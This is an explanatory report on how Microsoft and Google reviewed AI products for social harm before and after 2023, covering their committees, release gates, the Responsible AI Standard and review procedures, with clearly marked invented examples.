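# Internal responsible-AI reviews at large technology companies before 2023

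## What was a responsible-AI review, and why did companies create them?

A responsible-AI review is a company's internal check of whether an AI product, research project or customer deal could harm people or society. Microsoft began such reviews in 2016 or 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. The reviewers were mostly employees (managers, engineers, lawyers, social scientists and human-rights specialists) who sat on committees or worked in a dedicated office. *Voice mimicry and mind control*, a Reuters article published by Euronews, describes some of the cases they had received by 2021: software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample, a financial firm's request for help deciding whom to lend to, and a client's request to adapt face recognition to spot fevers.

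How much these reviews mattered depends on what they could block, what they did block, and what lasted after they ended. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies themselves, through blog posts, annual reports and interviews with the people who ran the reviews.

Frontier safety frameworks are newer than responsible-AI reviews. A framework of this kind is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them. These policies commonly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, fixed in advance, at which further review or stronger safeguards begin. Microsoft now has both reviews and a framework. It reports more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses of AI in the year to June 2026 in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), which also describes an update to its Frontier Governance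 Framework.

### How a launch ordinarily gets approved

Large software companies had pre-release product checks long before they had AI committees. At Microsoft, the main procedure is the Security Development Lifecycle, a series of security and privacy steps that every development team has to follow. It has been required across the company since 2004, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

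Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 guide to the release stage, shows how the last step works, though Microsoft offers it as an illustration, not the exact process for every product. A security adviser reviews the known threats, the bugs the team put off and the results of the automated tools, which takes from a few days to six weeks. The adviser then passes the product, passes it with recorded exceptions, or withholds approval. Products in the top class for privacy impact also need a privacy adviser's signature. If the adviser and the team cannot agree, the product cannot ship. The team must then fix what it can or take the dispute to higher management, with a report explaining the risk and the reasons for the dispute.

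This is a release gate, a point that a product may not pass without a named approval. Taking the dispute to someone more senior is called escalation. The adviser can stop the product, but an executive makes the final decision.

Google defines a launch as any new code that makes a visible change to an application, and it has sometimes made up to 70 launches a week, according to its *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. A team of launch coordination engineers audits new services and approves the ones it judges safe, meaning roughly that they will stay up. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers server capacity, machine failures, monitoring, security and the rollout schedule. It has no item on harm to people or society. The sample questions Google published later include whether a user could abuse the service, but the suggested remedy is to limit how many requests each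 user can make.

Companies also run legal checks. To release open-source code, for example, a Google engineer needs a manager's approval, and reviewers look for problems with patents, licences, privacy and national law. According to Google's guide *Getting Approval*, which still includes instructions for 2020 interns, reviewers also check anything that contains machine learning against the company's AI Principles.

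Google's launch engineers had learned that developers under deadline pressure bypass any process they find too burdensome. So they kept the launch checklist short and added a question only for a good reason, ideally a previous launch disaster. AI reviews were added to the checklist in much the same way.

### What an AI review added

A product can pass every one of these checks and still do damage. Suppose a company builds a tool that ranks rental applicants for landlords. The servers cope with the load, the encryption is sound and the licences are in order. But the tool has learned from landlords' past choices, and it ranks applicants with foreign surnames below others who earn the same. Neither the security adviser nor the launch engineer is looking for that. A lawyer might catch it where housing law covers the case, but only if somebody has compared the two groups' rankings.

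A responsible-AI review makes someone responsible for weighing a product's possible benefits against its possible harms. Google said in December 2018 that reviewers in its new process assessed the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes for each product and deal. This requires a different sort of judgement from a security review. A security adviser can check a product against a list of known vulnerabilities, but nobody had a comparable list for harm to society, so two reasonable reviewers could assess the same product and disagree.

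The reviews also covered work that the ordinary checks might never reach because it was not a product launch, such as customer contracts and academic papers. Google's reviewers examined both. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes how they considered whether publishing a paper on synthetic speech might help people deceive others.

### Principles, standards, advisers and gates

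Company announcements in this period often ran together four things that do different jobs. The rental tool helps to keep them apart.

A statement of principles sets out what a company supports and opposes. One of the aims Google adopted in 2018 was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. That aim clearly applies to the tool, but it does not specify how large a gap between groups counts as unfair, who should measure the gap, or what should happen if the result is bad.

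A written standard turns principles into tasks. The second version of the Microsoft Responsible AI Standard calls for impact assessments, documentation of what a system can and cannot do, and human oversight. An impact assessment is the product team's written account of a system's intended uses, the people it affects and its possible harms. Under such a standard, the makers of the rental tool would have to write down who could lose a home because of a bad ranking and tell landlords what the tool is not fit for. Even a demanding standard achieves little unless someone checks that teams have done this work.

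An advisory body gives an opinion and leaves the decision to someone else. Its members might hear from the team, study the test results and recommend that the company sell the tool only to landlords who agree to read every rejected application themselves. The head of the product division can still release the tool without that restriction.

With a release gate, the tool can't be released until a named person or group approves it. A gate is therefore the only one of the four that can stop a launch by itself. It doesn't guarantee good judgement, since the reviewers may approve everything, and an executive above them can usually overrule a refusal, as Microsoft's security process shows.

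One of the two sources of the confusion is loose wording. On the day Google published its principles, it called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. Six months later, it accurately described the same principles as "intentionally high-level" and gave this as a reason it needed a review process.

A single body can also do more than one job. Microsoft's Aether committee (the name stands for AI and ethics in engineering and research) was set up to make recommendations. Yet Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who co-founded and chaired it, writes on his web page *Aether Committee* that in 2017 one of its working groups proposed sending sensitive cases to a special review with "potential gating". At Google, the senior experts whom reviewers consulted had authority over launch decisions, according to Google's 2019 update. An ethics committee's power therefore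 depends on whether a product can ship without its approval and who can overrule it.

### From Tay to the AI Principles

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter. By Friday, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologised for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), under a heading about racist, sexist and antisemitic posts.

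The link between Tay and what came next is partly inferred. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) traces the company's programme to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who it says set "a clear course" in 2016. But Tay closely fits a practice that the companies described to Reuters in 2021. According to Euronews, they acknowledged that five years earlier they had been launching chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards, and dealing with misuse or biased results in later updates.

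A less visible failure was that face recognition software was bad at identifying people with dark skin. In March 2019, Harry Shum, then Microsoft's executive vice president for AI and research, spoke of flaws that the industry had failed to anticipate. MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies must anticipate the looming risks as AI gets creative* gives the face recognition problem as the leading example. Shum said that Microsoft had since improved its own tools by adding altered photographs with a wider range of skin colours and lighting to its databases. Such an error is easy to miss before release because a system can be accurate on average but perform poorly for one group, and the launch checks described above did not require anyone to measure accuracy for each group separately.

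In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage, as part of Project Maven. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the contract as part of a larger push to sell cloud services to the government. In the spring of 2018 employees circulated a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out of the project. It had more than 3,100 signatures when the press first reported on it, in The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and later passed 4,000.

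The signatories wanted an end to Maven. They also asked Google to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Publishing a policy without enforcing it would not have met this demand.

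On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let its military AI contract lapse in March 2019. Three people told Gizmodo that Greene said Google would not choose the project now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) repeats that account and adds that Google would release ethical principles within a week. Sources told The Intercept (2018) that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

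Pichai published the AI Principles on Thursday 7 June, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. They list seven objectives, along with four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

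Google's principles gave the protesters less than they had asked for and left a good deal to judgment. They excluded technologies that cause overall harm, but where there was a material risk of harm, Google would still proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so someone had to weigh the two. It was also arguable whether the principles ruled out Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage is not a weapon, but the principles also covered technology that serves mainly to "directly facilitate" injury, and whether Maven did so depended on what the footage was for.

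Google responded by creating a formal review process, which ran from a team handling daily work up to a council of senior executives. By December 2018, Google had completed more than 100 reviews by its own count. That number is weak evidence of how strict the reviews were, since Google also said that most of the cases fit the principles. The process grew out of a staff protest against a contract. The protest hastened, and may have produced, a set of principles that were too general to apply without reviewers.

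### When the reviews began

The dates usually given for the first review bodies come from Reuters. According to the Euronews version of the Reuters report, Microsoft established its ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM established theirs in 2018, as political and public scrutiny of AI failures grew. Reuters does not link IBM's board to a particular incident.

In *Aether Committee*, Horvitz gives an earlier date for Microsoft, writing that he and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016. But he also calls 2017 the committee's first year, so the two accounts probably differ less than they seem to. The founders may have agreed on the committee in 2016 and had it working in 2017. Microsoft also dates its first AI principles to 2016, and it published the six it still uses in 2018.

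Microsoft began reviewing some AI work before review became a routine condition of release. By March 2019 it had had principles for about three years, a working committee for about two, and a special procedure for cases that somebody had recognised as sensitive, but the standard checks for every product did not yet include one for AI. On 25 March, Shum told a conference in San Francisco that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an AI ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility audits that new products already had to undergo (Boyle, 2019, *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist*).

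## How did Microsoft's review work?

Microsoft checked its AI work in two ways. From 2017, a group of reviewers examined individual products and deals that could seriously affect people's lives, which Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. From 2019, teams also had a company-wide rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. The accounts of both come almost entirely from Microsoft and its staff. They describe the rules in detail but are much weaker evidence of how often teams followed them.

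### Who advised and who decided

Aether, Microsoft's advisory committee on AI, drew its members from research, engineering, law, ethics and policy. Working groups did much of its work. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a short statement from 2020, lists six groups, which covered sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explaining AI reasoning, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. The working groups also produced software, including Fairlearn, a toolkit for measuring and reducing differences in how well a system serves different groups of people. The Standard later recommended Fairlearn to product teams.

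According to Eric Horvitz's website, the Sensitive Uses group reviewed particular cases and took new or difficult ones to the full Aether committee. If a question was still open, Aether brought the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives, a summary and often several options with their drawbacks. The group's reviews and guidance led the company to decline some customer deals and limit others, according to the same site. The reviewers clearly had influence, but bringing options to executives is an advisory role, even if the executives usually take the advice.

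In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI and moved the Sensitive Uses review there. Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel, came to lead the Office. The Office writes the company-wide rules, helps teams and customers follow them, reviews sensitive cases and works on public policy. Aether kept its advisory role and turned to newer questions, including studies of GitHub Copilot and GPT-4 before their release.

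The move mattered because the Office, unlike Aether, could write rules, require teams to report to it and attach conditions to projects. Under one clause of the Standard, it could also decide what happened to a system that had failed its tests.

The Office could not monitor every product group itself, so from 2020 it relied on Responsible AI Champs, employees whose managers nominated them to do this work alongside their full-time jobs. Champs explained the rules, helped colleagues apply them and passed on sensitive cases. Microsoft's training unit *Discuss practices for responsible AI at Microsoft* describes their focus as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". A Champ who thought a product was dangerous could warn the team's leaders and alert the Office, but the unit does not mention any power to block a release.

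According to the same unit, the Senior Leadership Team is "the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel, and significant" matters. Aether and the Champs therefore advised, the Office decided within the rules it administered, and the executives had the final say on matters escalated to them. Microsoft presents it as a strength that no single organisation or person leads the work. One drawback is that when Microsoft releases a questionable product, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reviewers missed the problem, approved the product or were overruled.

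### What counted as a Sensitive Use

Aether's working group proposed the criteria in 2017, and Horvitz calls them "remarkably stable" since. An AI product or service is a Sensitive Use if its use or misuse has "a significant probability of" any of these effects:

1. "causing significant physical or psychological injury to an individual";
2. having "a consequential negative impact on an individual's legal position or life opportunities";
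3. "restricting, infringing upon, or undermining the ability to realize an individual's human rights".

The second criterion covers a person's legal status, such as being an adult, a guardian or a citizen, and their legal rights, such as those in a criminal case. It also covers whether they can get credit, schooling, a job, health care, housing, insurance or welfare, and on what terms. The rights in the third criterion include privacy, free movement, free expression and freedom from discrimination. Because misuse counts, a team could not avoid review by saying it never intended the harmful use.

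The form that teams fill in sets a lower threshold. The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, which Microsoft (2022) published alongside the second version of the Standard, requires a team to answer yes if use or misuse of the system "could" have one of the three effects. The form does not mention probability, and its second criterion omits the word "negative". A team whose software sorts job applications might argue that serious harm is improbable, but it can hardly deny that the software could affect somebody's access to employment.

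The product team still decides whether its product is a sensitive use, and the team usually wants to ship. The Standard requires the team to check again at least once a year, and Microsoft expects all employees to report sensitive uses. Both rules make it harder to miss a case, but neither has an independent person decide which products the reviewers see.

Restricted Uses are a separate category. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure published by the OECD, says that these uses carry specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment, and that the Office defines them and updates them periodically. The team checks whether its product matches a Restricted Use, records any match and follows the existing rule, whereas for a Sensitive Use reviewers have to work out what the particular product needs.

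The public version of Microsoft's Standard does not list the Restricted Uses, and Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from it before release. Some later additions are public. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company created restricted uses to match the practices that the European Union's AI Act bans, such as social scoring. Microsoft also has a category of "unsupported uses", mostly to warn customers about uses that the team did not design or test the system for, or that Microsoft advises against.

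### The route of a case

A case began with a report to the Office, normally because a product team had ticked one of the three boxes on its form, though Champs and other employees could also report one. The reviewers then established the facts in what Horvitz calls a "deep dive" and looked for precedent in earlier decisions. Precedent partly made up for the lack of a list of known harms. For instance, if the reviewers had already settled what a bank must do before using a model to assess borrowers, they would not need to work from the general principle of fairness again for the next bank. Microsoft has published selected case studies, but too few for an outsider to check whether it treated similar cases alike.

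By 2024 a full-time team handled the cases, with members trained in engineering, law, social science, cybersecurity and international relations. For difficult social and technical questions, the team could consult the Sensitive Uses Panel, a wider group of specialists in human rights, privacy, security and social science. Microsoft describes these specialists as also coming from within the company, so the reviewers had the same employer as the team they were reviewing.

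The reviewers' discussion produces guidance for the product team, and sometimes for the whole company, along with requirements that often go beyond the Standard. After one review, for example, a tool that drafts conclusions for radiologists could not put a draft into a patient's record without the radiologist's sign-off. Clause A2.2 of the Standard obliges a team to follow any such requirements. This obligation is probably the strongest control in the system, since it lets reviewers set conditions that a team can be required to meet before launch.

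The hardest cases go up to the Senior Leadership Team. Under clause RS3.9, product teams must also send the Office any unresolved issue about the Standard.

### The Responsible AI Standard

Most AI systems were not Sensitive Uses, and the Standard was the main check on them. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and later judged it vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the second, according to a Microsoft reference guide. The company published this version in June 2022. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022), the announcement, described it as "specific, actionable guidance" that went further than the usual high-level principles.

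The document divides each of Microsoft's six principles into goals and each goal into numbered requirements, some with recommended tools. There are 17 goals.

| Principle | Goals | Which systems they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fitness for purpose; A4 data governance; A5 human oversight and control | All |
| Transparency | T1 intelligibility for decision making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure that people are dealing with AI | T2 covers all; T1 covers systems that inform decisions by or about people; T3 covers systems that could pass for a human or produce realistic fake media |
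| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | Depends on what the system does |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remedies; RS3 monitoring and evaluation | All |
| Privacy and security | PS1 privacy; PS2 security | Wherever Microsoft's existing policies apply |
| Inclusiveness | I1 accessibility | Wherever Microsoft's existing standards apply |

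The last three goals are about a line each and refer to policies Microsoft already had, so the new material is in the other fourteen.

A team starts with an impact assessment early in a project. The team describes the system's intended uses, their likely effects on people, how the system could fail or be misused, and what part humans will play in its decisions. Under clause A1.2, the team must then go through the assessment with its reviewers and "secure all required approvals" before development starts.

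This requirement can stop a project before anyone has written code, when stopping wastes the least work. But the reviewers have to decide before there are any test results, so they can only guess at the likely harms. The clause also lets each organisation within Microsoft decide who its reviewers are and which approvals it needs. The template's only minimum is that the product manager should verify that the form is complete. A division could insist on independent reviewers, but the public text does not require it to.

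Clause A1.3 requires the team to update and review the assessment every year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. The clause doesn't repeat the requirement to secure approvals. Divisions may well have required a second sign-off under their own procedures, but the only approval the Standard explicitly requires comes when the reviewers know least about the system.

After that, much depends on the Responsible Release Criteria, Microsoft's term for the performance or error levels a system should reach before release. The Standard specifies what teams must measure but sets no numbers. Under clause F2.4, for instance, the team chooses the maximum allowed difference between the rates at which a system gives opportunities to different groups. This is reasonable, since no single error rate would suit both a spell-checker and a tool for detecting disease. But a team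 in a hurry can set itself an easy target, and it is then up to the reviewers to notice.

### An invented example: scoring job interviews

Suppose a Microsoft team wants to build a tool that scores recorded job interviews to help employers decide whom to invite to a second round. The tool and the figures that follow are made up.

The team fills in the impact assessment and finds no Restricted Use that fits, but the tool could affect access to employment, so the team reports a Sensitive Use. The project can stop here if the reviewers named on the form withhold their approval under A1.2, or if the Sensitive Uses review imposes requirements that the team cannot meet. Suppose instead that everyone agrees to go ahead, on condition that a recruiter looks at each rejection before it goes out.

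The team writes its release criteria and tests the finished tool on 1,000 old interviews. Of the applicants, 800 are native speakers of the interview language and 200 are not. Experienced interviewers had judged 40% of each group suitable.

| Test | Team's own limit | Result | What the Standard requires next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants whom the tool rejects | At most 10% | 9% | Nothing more on this criterion |
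| Gap between the rates at which it recommends native and non-native speakers | At most 5 points | 10 points (40% against 30%) | Reconsider the design, record any justification, tell customers about the remaining gap (F2.6 to F2.9) |
| Suitable applicants whom it rejects when the interview was by phone | At most 12% | 20% | Try to fix it; failing that, reassess the intended uses and update the documents (RS1.8) |
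| Deliberately wrong scores that recruiters notice | At least 80% | 55% | Agree a plan for managing the gap (A5.7) |
| Recruiters who can explain what a score means | At least 90% | 84% | Agree a plan for managing the gap (T1.6) |

The tool wrongly rejects 36 of the 400 suitable applicants: 16 of the 320 native speakers (5%) and 20 of the 80 non-native speakers (25%). The first result looks fine because it doesn't show this gap. The fairness goals require the team to compare groups, so the team should find the gap before release.

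The requirements for responding to the gap are less strict. The team must reconsider its training data and design, and consult a lawyer about any trade-offs. Suppose it retrains the tool and the gap in recommendations shrinks from ten points to seven, still above its limit of five. The team must then document any factors that justify the remaining gap and publish the gap for customers. This goal doesn't prevent the team from releasing the tool. The employers will know about the gap, but the applicants it disadvantages may not.

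The recruiters' poor performance is arguably worse, since the tool could go ahead only on the condition that they would catch its mistakes. Under A5.7 the team must consult the named reviewers and, because this is a Sensitive Use, the Office. Together they develop a plan for "how the gap will be managed until it can be closed". The plan could be to delay the launch, or to launch with three customers and train their recruiters. This wording, which T1.6 also uses, allows a tool to ship with a known fault. Microsoft's older security process was stricter, since an unresolved dispute with the security adviser kept a product from shipping.

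Whether the launch stops at this point therefore depends less on the release criteria than on the earlier Sensitive Uses review. If the Office required that recruiters catch 80% of the wrong scores before release, clause A2.2 binds the team and the 55% result halts the launch. If the 80% was only the team's own criterion, the result leads to a plan instead of a halt.

The Office has an explicit decision to make in a narrower situation. Suppose a hospital group wants to use the tool to hire nurses, and its quality rules allow no more than 3% of suitable applicants to be rejected. This is a Sensitive Use with requirements beyond those the team designed for, so RS3.4 calls for a separate evaluation. If the evaluation shows that the tool wrongly rejects 8%, the Office reviews the results and decides how to proceed. It could refuse the hospital's use or permit it with conditions. It could also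 accept a looser limit, since the clause allows changes to the release criteria as long as the team documents them.

A year after launch, an employer compares the scores of 500 people it hired with their performance at work and finds no relation between the two. This is evidence that the tool does not work for its intended purpose, so A3.7 and its near-duplicate RS3.7 apply. The team can remove the use from its customer-facing materials and warn current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. Neither clause specifies who chooses. Under the first option, existing customers could keep scoring applicants with a tool that Microsoft no longer recommends for that purpose. If the team withdraws the tool, it should be able to do so quickly, because RS2.3 requires a rollback plan with an estimate of how long the rollback would take.

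There is a case for requiring a plan, rather than automatically blocking a release, when a system misses its release criteria. If missing a target always blocked a release, teams would have a strong reason to choose targets they were sure to meet. A team that expects a discussion instead can set higher targets and report its failures honestly. This only works if the reviewers are willing to delay a product. The Office reviewed Sensitive Uses, but divisions picked the reviewers for everything else, and nothing in the public text ensures that those reviewers were independent.

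### The Standard, the Office and Aether in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 Standard described systems with defined uses and measurable error rates, so it suited a tool for scoring interviews better than a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and guidance in 2024 and 2025 on topics such as systems that remember their users or operate a computer for them. It then rebuilt the Standard with the help of more than 80 employees from over 30 teams, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (1 September 2026).

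The new version has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. A Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds, and a new Deployer Chapter covers AI applications that it buys from others and uses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains the other main change, a division between core requirements that always apply and scenario requirements for particular cases, which the company can revise more quickly. Scenarios include AI agents, emotionally sensitive conversations and the most capable models.

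The Office still runs the Sensitive Uses review, under nearly the same three criteria. It has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. The total does not show how many ended in a refusal. More than 30% of the latest year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

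In practice the category seems to have widened. Microsoft writes that Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and manage calendars, qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities. The three criteria, however, concern what happens to people rather than what a technology can do. Reviewers may have reasoned that an agent with access to somebody's email could cause one of the three harms. In 2025 the Office also began a programme to examine new capabilities before formal policy covers them.

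Most generative AI products go through a different pre-release check, which handled more than 1,300 cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Teams now answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. This makes it harder for a team to persuade itself that its product is harmless, although the team still supplies the facts.

The final check also looks firmer in Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated account of how the company's own IT department works, than it did in the 2022 text. A team first registers its system, and a Champ reviews the initial assessment. Before launch, staff from the Office, security, privacy and other teams examine sensitive and generative systems in a "release assessment". A project is ready to go live once it "clears all the requirements and reviews". Champs in this account review as well as advise, a larger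 role than they have in the training unit. The department mostly builds tools for Microsoft's employees, such as an agent that finds lunch on campus, so its experience may not apply to a flagship product with a public launch date.

A Responsible AI Council now sits above the Office. It meets every quarter and is led by Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, each accountable for whether their own group follows the rules. This gives the rules senior backing, and it also means that the executives who answer for compliance run the groups that build and sell the products. A committee of the board receives regular reports.

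Aether was still active in 2025, when Microsoft listed it among the teams that help identify, measure and reduce risks. The list also included Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

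## How did Google's review work?

Google's reviewers could refuse a project, and its senior executives could turn a refusal into policy for several products. But many products never reached the reviewers. Until about 2022, Google mostly let product teams decide whether to ask for a review, whereas Microsoft required its teams to report every Sensitive Use. Google described its procedure in some detail in its annual updates, but most of the evidence about the gaps comes from current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

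### Three tiers

The review structure Google announced in December 2018 had three groups. The Responsible Innovation team handled daily operations and made the first assessments. Its members, some part-time, included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and specialists in human rights, policy and privacy. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies and uses. A council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases and any decision that affected several products.

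Jen Gennai co-wrote the AI Principles with a group of experts in 2017 and founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, according to Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team started with half a dozen full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021).

The executive group was the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). Its members were senior product, research and business executives who served in rotation, and in 2021 there were more than a dozen of them, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The council could make rules as well as decide cases. In 2021, it allowed research on large language models to continue but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. Google said the council weighed "potential business opportunities against the ethical risks". Some members ran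 product groups, so the business interests they weighed included those of their own groups.

In 2021 Google still described three tiers of review, but it had reorganized them. The bottom tier now consisted of specialists inside the product teams who worked on user experience, privacy, and trust and safety (the prevention of abuse). The Responsible Innovation team had moved up to the middle tier, alongside several newer committees that each served one part of the company, and the ATRC remained at the top.

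### Committees for Cloud, Health and hardware

Google Cloud sells computing and AI to other organisations, so its reviewers had to consider what customers might do with a product as well as what Google had built. It had two committees, known internally as Iced Tea and Lemonaid. Andrew Moore, who ran AI and industry solutions at Google Cloud, thought both names were acronyms, but nobody there could remember what they stood for (Kahn, 2022, *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*).

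Iced Tea reviewed general tools that many customers could use, so its members had to imagine every plausible buyer. Moore's example was software to detect whether factory workers are wearing safety equipment. The same software might also invade workers' privacy, help managers block a union, or let a repressive government track dissidents. Lemonaid reviewed systems that a particular customer wanted Google to build, so its members knew who the customer was and what it wanted.

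Iced Tea's reviews looked at a product's social setting and at its opportunities and harms under each of the AI Principles. The committee then discussed the case live and gave the team an "alignment plan" to carry out. For custom deals, Google described a stricter process in which four senior executives all had to agree, so one doubtful member could hold up a deal, at least until the case was escalated.

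NDTV describes Lemonaid differently, as a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who voted on deals. Both descriptions date from 2021, and in both the committee consisted of Google's own staff. Perhaps the four executives made the formal decision after hearing from a larger group, since Google also said people from elsewhere in the company informed the discussions.

Google's Health Ethics Committee, formed in 2020, brought together people from bioethics, clinical medicine, law, privacy, research and business to decide ethical questions about health products and studies. In 2021 Google added a Health Ethics Cafe, an informal forum where any employee could raise a problem at any stage of a project. The hardest problems went to the committee.

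Consumer hardware was the last area to get its own review process. Google listed its devices division among those with a review body in 2021 and created the dedicated hardware process in 2022, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

The specialised committees also dealt with products already in use. Google's Covid-19 Community Mobility Reports tracked changes in people's movements, and the Health committee made a policy for winding them down if the quality of the data declined. Cloud did the same for its Covid-19 forecasting tool. A check that ended at launch would have missed any later decline in the data.

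### From request to decision

A review by the central team usually began with a request through an internal website, which also held case studies and guidance, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Before requesting a review, teams could take questions to experts during office hours or ask for a fairness test. Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes "an ongoing pipeline" of research papers, product ideas and other projects that the reviewers considered alongside the requests.

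In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee describes a less orderly intake process. Staff reportedly sorted submissions in Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS, a web form with no alerts and no deadlines unless a product was about to launch. The former employee said that a case could wait while its reviewer was on leave, and that many reviewers had no technical background. Google replied that these were old claims from one former employee and did not accurately describe how it launches AI products. The complaints about the form are plausible for a process that had grown quickly from a handful of people, but nobody else has publicly confirmed them in the same detail.

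The reviewer then worked out which of the AI Principles applied. Some needed a good deal of interpretation. Google had promised in 2018 not to build technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but countries disagree about both what counts as surveillance and what the norms are. In 2022 the team piloted a method for such cases. Reviewers asked what the technology would be used for, whether the user was a government, a company or an individual, and what safeguards could reduce the harm. Google worked with Business for Social Responsibility, an outside organisation, and concluded that any acceptable use must at least be legitimate, lawful, necessary and proportionate.

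The reviewers applied this method to Dynamic World, a dataset that uses satellite images to show changes in land use almost as they happen. They found that the environmental benefit outweighed the potential harm. The method was still a pilot four years after the promise, and until then reviewers had to decide what the surveillance rule meant with less guidance.

Reviewers then rated the risk. Google's 2022 framework based risk on the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers first looked at inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, and then matched the risks to measures that would reduce them. They worked from a list of possible harms that drew on academic research and hundreds of earlier reviews and consultations.

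An invented example shows how much depends on the scoring. Suppose reviewers score magnitude from 1 to 10. A photo app that people use a million times a day makes an insulting error, scored 2, once in every 1,000 uses. A medical tool that doctors use 500 times a day makes an error scored 10 once in every 10,000 uses.

- The photo app's daily risk is 2 × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 2,000.
- The medical tool's daily risk is 10 × 1/10,000 × 500 = 0.5.

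The app's calculated risk is 4,000 times the medical tool's, although only the medical tool could kill somebody. If a possible death scored 100,000 instead of 10, the medical tool's risk would be 5,000, higher than the app's. The arithmetic makes reviews more consistent, but somebody still has to decide how much worse a death is than an insult.

Google also told reviewers to count the harm of not launching. A tool that helps specialists diagnose disease might raise privacy concerns, for instance, but patients would lose its benefits if Google withheld it. Counting this harm is reasonable, but it gives an advantage to the product team, which knows the benefits best and has an incentive to describe them generously.

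Reviewers then looked to precedent, a method Google compared to case law. After a series of decisions against credit-scoring tools, Google Cloud adopted a policy of pausing all custom work of that kind. Reviewers could also consult fictional cases about future problems such as deepfakes, written by employees on a six-month ethics fellowship. Like Microsoft, Google kept most of its decisions private, so outsiders cannot tell how faithfully reviewers followed earlier decisions.

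Reviewers could consult colleagues who specialised in privacy, security or fairness, and sometimes outside experts. For Dynamic World, they consulted Business for Social Responsibility and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. The outside experts gave advice, but Google made the decision.

A review could end in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or non-approval, according to Google's 2022 post. A team must meet a condition but may be free to ignore a recommendation. Google's annual update for the same year lists the softer "more holistic rework" instead of non-approval. Most reviews ended in approval, provided the team took up the reviewers' suggestions. If a new application might affect several product areas, the ATRC made the final decision.

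### What reviewers asked for

Reviewers most often asked for testing and documentation. They often sent teams to ProFair, short for "product fairness", a group that tried to find biases and other weaknesses in AI products before launch. Testers came from a range of backgrounds, because other people may not notice a fault that affects speakers of one language or people with one skin tone. Trained volunteers supplemented the specialists. One volunteer scheme grew from 75 people at the end of 2021 to 423 a year later.

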